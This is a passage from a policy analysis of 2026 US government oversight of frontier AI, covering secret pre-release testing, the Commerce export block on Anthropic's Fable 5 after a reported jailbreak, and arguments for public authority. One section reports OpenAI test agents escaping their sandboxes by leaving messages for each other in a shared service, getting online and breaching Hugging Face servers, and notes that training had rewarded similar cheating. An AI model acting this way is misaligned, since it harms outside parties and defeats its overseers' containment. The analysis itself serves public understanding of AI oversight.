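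Altman told his staff about the plan on 24 June and sent a memo the next day. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He told staff that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, and he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

Altman also spoke to Lutnick that week. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model, in Axios' paraphrase of its source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that OpenAI had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the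 model without approval.

The limited preview began on 26 June with the flagship model, Sol, and two lesser versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's announcement was milder than Altman's memo. It said that the government had requested the preview and that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Officials could have been shown the list without having any say over it, whereas the memo described them approving customers one by one. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate official control to his own employees, while OpenAI had good reason to be tactful in public. OpenAI did not name any of the customers, so outsiders could not check whether they were the infrastructure operators the order refers to.

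Altman objected to officials controlling who could use the model, though he never objected to the testing. He told staff he had made clear to the government that this control was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI argued publicly that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it cannot charge customers who are left off the list. But the process does have this drawback, particularly for companies that wanted to use the model to find holes in their own software.

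CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The public release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

Neither side has disclosed what the testers found. The closest either has come is Altman's statement to CNBC on release day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with the government (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not describe the changes, which could have been repairs to safeguards that CAISI had broken or adjustments to the rollout that had little to do with safety.

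According to AsiaOne, OpenAI had judged Sol better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and below the company's own risk threshold, though it admitted that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Officials restricted the model anyway, perhaps because they were applying a stricter standard or wanted time to check OpenAI's claims themselves. Either would be a legitimate reason for a two-week delay, but without published results the public can't tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

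### The framework nobody outside can read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but declined to say what was in it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios raised this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

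Axios reported that on 4 August officials presented the final version of the framework to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the people meant to follow it are relying largely on memory. Officials also told the companies they planned a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

The framework's known contents come from people who attended, mostly through Axios. They said it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, you know what I mean. That may be good enough for the few leading labs, which do know, but a company slightly behind them has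 to guess whether its model is covered.

Leaving out open models is a strange choice on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for one that its developer can switch off. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Chinese labs were never likely to volunteer for an American review, but American open-model developers might have. Some of these American developers fear that customers will now prefer closed models that look government-approved, while others expect to gain from fewer hurdles.

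Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This saves testers from assessing a version that the developer will later change, but it also means the review comes after the developer has been running the model internally, perhaps for months. The Hugging Face breach began at that stage. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

The scheme might restrict internal use of a model during the review. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" over the 30 days, with the models kept in high-security environments and detailed logs of who opens them. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, joining the scheme would disrupt labs' work, because they use their newest models for their own research and programming. But the order requires protection against insider risk when the government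 has access, so the limits might apply to government employees instead.

The White House has not published a list of participants, but the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, though that is a weaker commitment than promising to submit a particular model. The framework seems to have brought in Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

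Accounts differ on whether officials invited smaller developers. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that a variety of smaller companies attended. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's reporting that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest labs.

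The framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which suggests that CAISI's testing would continue under it. A mix of officials will run each review, with no single agency in charge. Representative Trahan, whose FRONTIER bill would create a civilian regulator, complained that this kind of oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a published benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it and might show attackers which skills officials fear most. These reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners.

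### How voluntary is the review?

The administration has consistently said that companies do not legally need its permission to release a model. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's fact sheet on the order, repeats the clause against licensing and adds that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The official who denied giving OpenAI permission in July said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

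This accurately describes what the June order requires. A developer can ignore the scheme without breaking any rule in it. The law firm Crowell & Moring also describes the order as setting up a "voluntary regulatory regime".

The scheme is voluntary, but that gives developers little protection because the order leaves Commerce's export powers intact and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Infosecurity Magazine expected the scheme's force to depend on whether Congress later tied it to procurement or export rules. Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, without waiting for Congress.

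A lab that declines a review therefore risks a similar directive, as Emil Michael of the Super Intelligence Force has hinted. The lab also loses its role in choosing the trusted partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything the Biden administration produced.

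Taking part does not guarantee a lab protection from government action either. Diana Kelley, the security chief at the software company Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes work only when they create real accountability. She gave the example of reporting software flaws privately to the company responsible. That practice matured once companies added clear channels, timelines and safe-harbour terms, which are promises not to punish people who follow the procedure. Trump's order has a timeline but no safe harbour. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI when Commerce acted against it, and a lab that completes the full 30 days could still receive an export letter the next day.

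Labs also have reasons other than fear to take part. Government testers may know about threats that a company does not, and a lab can show a completed review to nervous customers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before any official had pulled a model. OpenAI was also working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios' source. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software companies, welcomed the order as a voluntary and phased approach, TechTarget reported.

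So handing over a model for testing looks mostly voluntary, at least for the largest labs, but OpenAI does not seem to have freely chosen to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. It had not expected that condition and said openly that it disliked it. It accepted about two weeks after its closest rival had lost two products to the Commerce Department, whose secretary personally called Altman about the release. No law prevented Altman from refusing, but few chief executives would have taken the risk.

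Smaller developers that have never seen the framework can't easily decide whether to volunteer for it. Semafor reported worries in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would stay away because they know too little about it.

Review had become routine for the leading labs by September. Altman confirmed that before release, the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. He said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the process was voluntary, and added, "But we of course did it." No leading lab is known to have skipped the review and released a powerful model, which would be the clearest test of whether developers can decline without consequences.

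## What happened when the executive ordered a released model withdrawn?

Anthropic let the government test its newest model before launch, but the Commerce Department forced the model off the market three days after release. Because customers were already using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the case is the best evidence of how the executive uses its power to withdraw a model.

### Launch, withdrawal and return

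On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests for signs of a cyberattack. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that when a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

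According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's model-testing body), private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break these safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks altogether.

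Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites unnamed officials who described tense calls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

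Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order left US citizens free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Even knowing who held each account would not have been enough, because an American company might have programmers in Toronto or engineers on work visas in Texas. Greenberg Traurig also points out that many firms had built the models into internal tools that send requests automatically. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours.

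Reddie remarks in passing that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and the shutdown did make the order's effects hard to ignore. Still, Anthropic would have risked prosecution by guessing which users were American. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that keeping foreign researchers away from the model could slow the repairs the government wanted.

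Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that talks had produced "significant progress", but he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, since they had approved each organisation on the list.

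Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in the models and address them;
- to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
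- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

The second commitment covers much more than one flaw in one model. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It described these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, so it might have offered some of them anyway. CNA reported that Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory approval system.

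### How serious was the jailbreak?

Most of the government's public case came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

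Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That is more worrying than finding a flaw, and closer to what Sacks described. But Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the technique gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it couldn't get elsewhere.

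Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, ran those comparisons itself while preparing to list on the stock market. There is little independent evidence, though most of it favours the company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and objected to the word "jailbreak". A group of cybersecurity experts also wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order. Hoefer cautioned at the time that almost all the public information was secondhand.

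Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This finding would be awkward for Lutnick, since CAISI is part of his department. But the public has only Anthropic's account of it, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

The best evidence for the government's side is Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those same abilities, so officials could reasonably have treated a small breach as a sign that a larger one was possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also finds a factual basis in the public record for Commerce's worry about foreign military intelligence. This evidence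 supports caution about the model in general, but the government already knew of those abilities when it helped test the safeguards before launch, so whether there was an emergency on 12 June depends on what the Amazon researchers had added to what it knew.

Officials have not explained that in the published parts of Lutnick's letters. News outlets reported another motive, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody in government raised it.

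Part of the disagreement arose because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding added almost no ability and worked only narrowly. But it involved a request that resembled routine software maintenance, so it might score high for ease of use, and the two sides could still have disagreed in June even with a shared scale.

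### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce could restrict ordinary customers, who never receive the weights, only if using a model remotely counts as an export.

For years, Commerce told companies that this kind of service was not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that customers could use cloud software remotely without triggering the controls, as long as they received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

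The deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights or design, and according to the Harvard Law Review, calling a conversation with the model a release is a considerable stretch.

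The Commerce Department would probably argue that foreign users can take the technology abroad through distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs copy its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation should not make a chat count as a release. This is a persuasive reading of the rules, but it does less to answer the security worry, because Anthropic says rivals already use distillation.

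The alternative theory, that Commerce was controlling only dangerous answers, fits the letter badly. Lutnick named the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't give BIS that power. Given the bill and the bureau's own opinions, Commerce has the weaker argument, though legislators do sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

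A judge may never rule on whether the directive was legal. Legion, an American company that builds software for litigators, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to cancel. The case could continue if the judge thinks the government is likely to impose similar controls again.

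Mayer Brown warns that until then, any company that sells AI-driven cloud services to foreigners has reason to worry about a similar letter. The firm suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone who had access to Fable 5, since the model had been out for only three days. They lost it for almost three weeks but kept Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, so most of them went back to the tool they had used the week before.

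Some businesses already depended on the new model. Legion, whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company seeking an urgent court order has a strong incentive to use such words, and Legion could presumably have gone back to an older model. Legion argued more convincingly that a company can't make up lost ground in such a fast-moving market.

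Foreign security teams waited longer than American ones for access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but its published summary does not measure the damage. When the model returned on 26 June, it went only to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. The order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, so partners that already had it probably still had some help.

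Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue in either of its two statements. The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many attacks, if any, the shutdown prevented. Some disruption continued after the order ended, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless requests more often. MeriTalk reported that some routine coding and debugging tasks therefore went to Opus 4.8 while Anthropic refined the classifier.

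### Was the procedure fair?

A fair procedure needs a legal basis, stated reasons, evidence the company can examine, a chance to reply and a quick way to correct mistakes. Commerce did reasonably well on speed but badly on reasons and evidence.

The order's legal basis was arguable. Lutnick acted under an existing statute, but he applied it to hosted access against his own department's published guidance. He may also have skipped the interagency and public notice process that, according to members of Congress, the law requires before officials control an emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

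Lutnick's stated reason, which Dawn reported as a fear that foreign military intelligence would use the model, was too general to be useful and did not explain why the ban had to cover Canadians. Sacks talked about a jailbreak, and the press reported on a Chinese intrusion. These problems need different fixes. A better classifier would stop a jailbreak, tighter account security would keep out intruders, and customer checks would help against foreign spies. Anthropic eventually resolved the matter with a classifier, which suggests that the jailbreak was the main concern, and officials could have said so in the letter.

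Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. It had also read a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order. The company went through the evidence with officials and Amazon over the following two weeks, but the public still has not been able to examine it.

Anthropic had more of a chance to reply than its first statement suggests. If Sacks is right, officials asked for a fix before they used export law, and Anthropic refused. The 12 June statement neither mentions nor denies such a request. Even so, any discussion took place by telephone over a matter of hours. The department that made the accusation also decided whether it was true, and customers had no say.

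Commerce met Anthropic's staff within three days, restored part of the access after 14 days and lifted the remaining restrictions after 18. Few courts or regulators would have finished sooner. But the order ran "until further notice", so Anthropic depended on Lutnick's willingness to end it, and his department never said it had made a mistake. If Sacks's account is correct, the order succeeded in getting a dangerous flaw repaired in under three weeks, but if Anthropic's is correct, the company had to make promises about its future models to get the government to reverse its own mistake.

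### Should officials act first and explain later?

There is a good case for moving this fast. Hoefer points out that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. An attacker could have used Fable 5 over that first weekend, and a public explanation of the jailbreak might have taught others how to do it. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to undo than a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on, and its customers had older models to use in the meantime.

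This justifies keeping technical details from the public for a while, but not from Anthropic. The company already knew the model's weaknesses better than anyone in government, and it needed the details to fix the flaw. Officials could have attached the evidence to the letter without delaying the order by an hour. The argument from urgency is strong for the first few days, when nobody knows how bad the flaw is, but much weaker in the third week, after specialists on both sides have examined it.

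It is also unclear whether Commerce applied a consistent standard. Hoefer contrasts restricting a model because it gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere with restricting it because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. If Commerce was acting for the first reason, it needed to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things. If it was acting for the second, it should have been just as worried about those other models. Yet they stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict rivals with comparable abilities. Officials may have had a good reason for treating Fable 5 differently, such as evidence that the jailbreak could reach further than Anthropic believed, but they have not made one public.

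## Why should government rather than the company have the last word?

Commerce handled the Fable 5 case badly in some respects, but many people who think so still want government to have the last word over frontier models. Some labs say they agree. The fullest statement by a lab is OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026). OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards, and that no single lab should decide how fast AI develops.

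OpenAI's proposal gives government less power than this suggests. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend fixes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". Developers would still make that decision, though they would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, a developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI published the paper in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in rules it could accept. Still, its reasons for public authority may be good even if its proposal doesn't go as far as they imply.

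### The people at risk have no say

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer from the decision to release that model, though they had no part in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. Extended to labs, the argument is that people deserve a say in decisions that put them in serious danger, as releasing a frontier model can. The public has no say inside a private company, so on this view someone who answers to the public should decide.

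The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it, because she has the right to choose. A lab could likewise claim a right to sell what it has built. That claim is a good answer to people who merely dislike the product, but a weak one to people it might kill. Nozick himself accepted that a community may forbid activities that only might harm others, as long as it compensates the people disadvantaged by the ban.

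A computer worm can spread beyond the United States, so people in Lagos and Toronto bear the risk too, and they can't vote for a US president. The argument that people at risk should have a say, strictly applied, therefore favours an international body. It still favours the US government over a company's board, because the government answers to at least some of those people.

### The company doesn't pay the full cost

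Suppose a release would earn a lab $5 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, twice the gain, so the lab ought to wait. But a company can't lose more than it has, so the bigger the catastrophe, the smaller the share of the damage it would pay for. A lab worth $965 billion, Anthropic's recent valuation, faces an expected loss of only about $1 billion, so the release looks like a good bet to its shareholders.

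Economists usually propose making companies pay for the harm they cause, through liability and compulsory insurance. OpenAI's paper likewise opposes blanket protection from lawsuits. For moderate harms, liability may work well enough without official approval. It works less well when the damages would bankrupt the company, or when victims can't prove which model an attacker used.

Officials don't bear all the consequences of their decisions either. A commerce secretary who approves a disastrous model might lose his job, while one who blocks a useful model may lose nothing, because people rarely learn that a cure arrived two years late. Companies also don't capture all the benefits of their products, which could make them too cautious in some cases. The external-cost argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a lab's own calculation, but it doesn't show that officials would calculate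 better.

### Competition pushes labs to release early

Two labs might both prefer to wait for better safeguards. But each would gain customers by releasing first and fall behind if it waited while the other released, so both release early. Neither can solve this alone, but an authority with power over both can make them wait.

Anthropic gave this reason when it weakened a well-known promise. Since September 2023 it had published a policy under which it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains this general promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of top research teams, in two situations:

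- Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

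Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown whether the risk was high. Anthropic also complained that government had acted slowly, and said that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place.

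The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the policy's second version, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

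Anthropic, a company known for caution, withdrew a promise partly because it didn't expect rivals to match it, which is good evidence that voluntary promises are fragile. The withdrawal doesn't show that competition has already led Anthropic to release a model it considered too dangerous, and the company said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise also has a reason to blame its competitors. Labs can sometimes slow down alone, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face breach.

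Anthropic's policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. These could be national regulators or, in the shorter term, independent auditors. But an American president who fears losing to China may want a model released early for much the same reasons as a chief executive. American regulators also can't make a Chinese lab wait, so government authority helps most with the race between American companies.

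### Labs misjudge their own systems

A lab might also make a dangerous decision because it misunderstands its own model. The best evidence is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during tests of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions by leaving messages for each other in a shared software service and using flaws in that service to get online. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. They eventually ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging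 Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there.

OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents online when they shouldn't have been.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It later rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but the managers responsible didn't know what the message board meant.
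- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and admits that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The company had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests or run its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

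The public knows about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI itself. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the signals from May and June. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing details, so its admissions are probably reliable.

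The breach is strong evidence that a leading lab can badly misjudge its control over a model, even when its own staff have seen warning signs. It also shows that a company's internal decisions can harm outsiders. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI.

But the breach offers little evidence about release decisions, since the main model never reached that stage. It also doesn't show that officials would have done better, because an official inside OpenAI might have read the June alert the same way as the staff on call. OpenAI's June paper limits its proposed duty to report incidents to "deployed models", but it also recommends outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, which might have found the weak monitoring. The breach is more direct evidence for letting outsiders see inside the labs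 than for giving them the final say.

### Only the state has secret intelligence and lawful force

A lab may know its model well but not know who is trying to steal it. OpenAI's paper lists federal resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and the ability to coordinate with allies. If an intelligence agency learns that a hostile state plans to use a particular model in an attack, the lab can't weigh that risk properly unless somebody tells it.

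Having secret evidence about a model's risks doesn't automatically entitle the government to the final say, because officials could brief a few cleared employees and let the company decide. OpenAI proposes something close to this, with CAISI drawing on secret expertise and then making recommendations. The case for a government decision is stronger if sharing the evidence would expose a spy, or if a lab hears the warning and releases the model anyway.

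Only the state may lawfully force a company to comply. A lab that discovers a new danger can hold back its own model, but it can't stop a competitor from selling a similar one. When many models share a danger, even a perfectly informed and well-meaning lab would need government to restrain its competitors. This is a better reason for public authority than the government's access to secret evidence, which it could share with the lab in a security briefing.

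### Should a company be able to refuse the military?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the bluntest argument for state authority early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered a supply-chain risk designation, which bars a supplier from some government contracts on security grounds.

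In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson claims that law depends on somebody with the power to enforce it. He cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If AI becomes that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that controls it could rival the US military, which no state will tolerate. He concludes that Anthropic must leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

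This is plausible as a prediction, although Thompson concedes that current models aren't nearly so powerful. But it is a weak justification, because a dictatorship wouldn't tolerate a rival power either, and that doesn't make its demands legitimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* objects that a designation meant to defend against foreign spies would let the government destroy any domestic company over a contract dispute, without legal review. Thompson himself calls the designation an extreme measure. His worry about Amodei holding so much power also applies to a president.

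Thompson also quotes, and says he agrees with, a democratic argument by Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are so vague that whoever interprets them makes military policy. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about vague terms is good.

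The philosopher Chiara Cordelli gives a more general version of this worry in *The Privatized State* (2020), a book about governments handing public work to private organisations. She argues that private actors lack the authority to make certain decisions on citizens' behalf, even if they would decide well, because citizens then live under the will of people who have no standing to act in their name. On this view, it wouldn't matter if Amodei's rules on surveillance were better than the Pentagon's.

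But declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. If the Pentagon dislikes Anthropic's terms, it can buy from another company, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. Thompson admits that one could see this as the right way for the dispute to end. Refusing to sell gives a company public power only when its model is so far ahead that the military has no real alternative. Anthropic wasn't in that position in early 2026, but a lab with a large enough lead might be.

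Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replies to critics of Anthropic that people may judge a decision by its outcome as well as its process. Someone can believe in civilian control of the military and still be glad that a company refused to help with mass surveillance. Thompson shares some of that discomfort about surveillance but wants new laws to deal with it.

### What the public says

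Americans prefer government to the companies, but they don't trust either very much. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, less than a week after Commerce acted against Anthropic. Its margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025.

| Survey | Question | Government | AI companies | Other answers |
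|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 15% | 35% not sure |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | 56% not familiar enough |
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | 20% (federal) | 15% | 43% independent experts |

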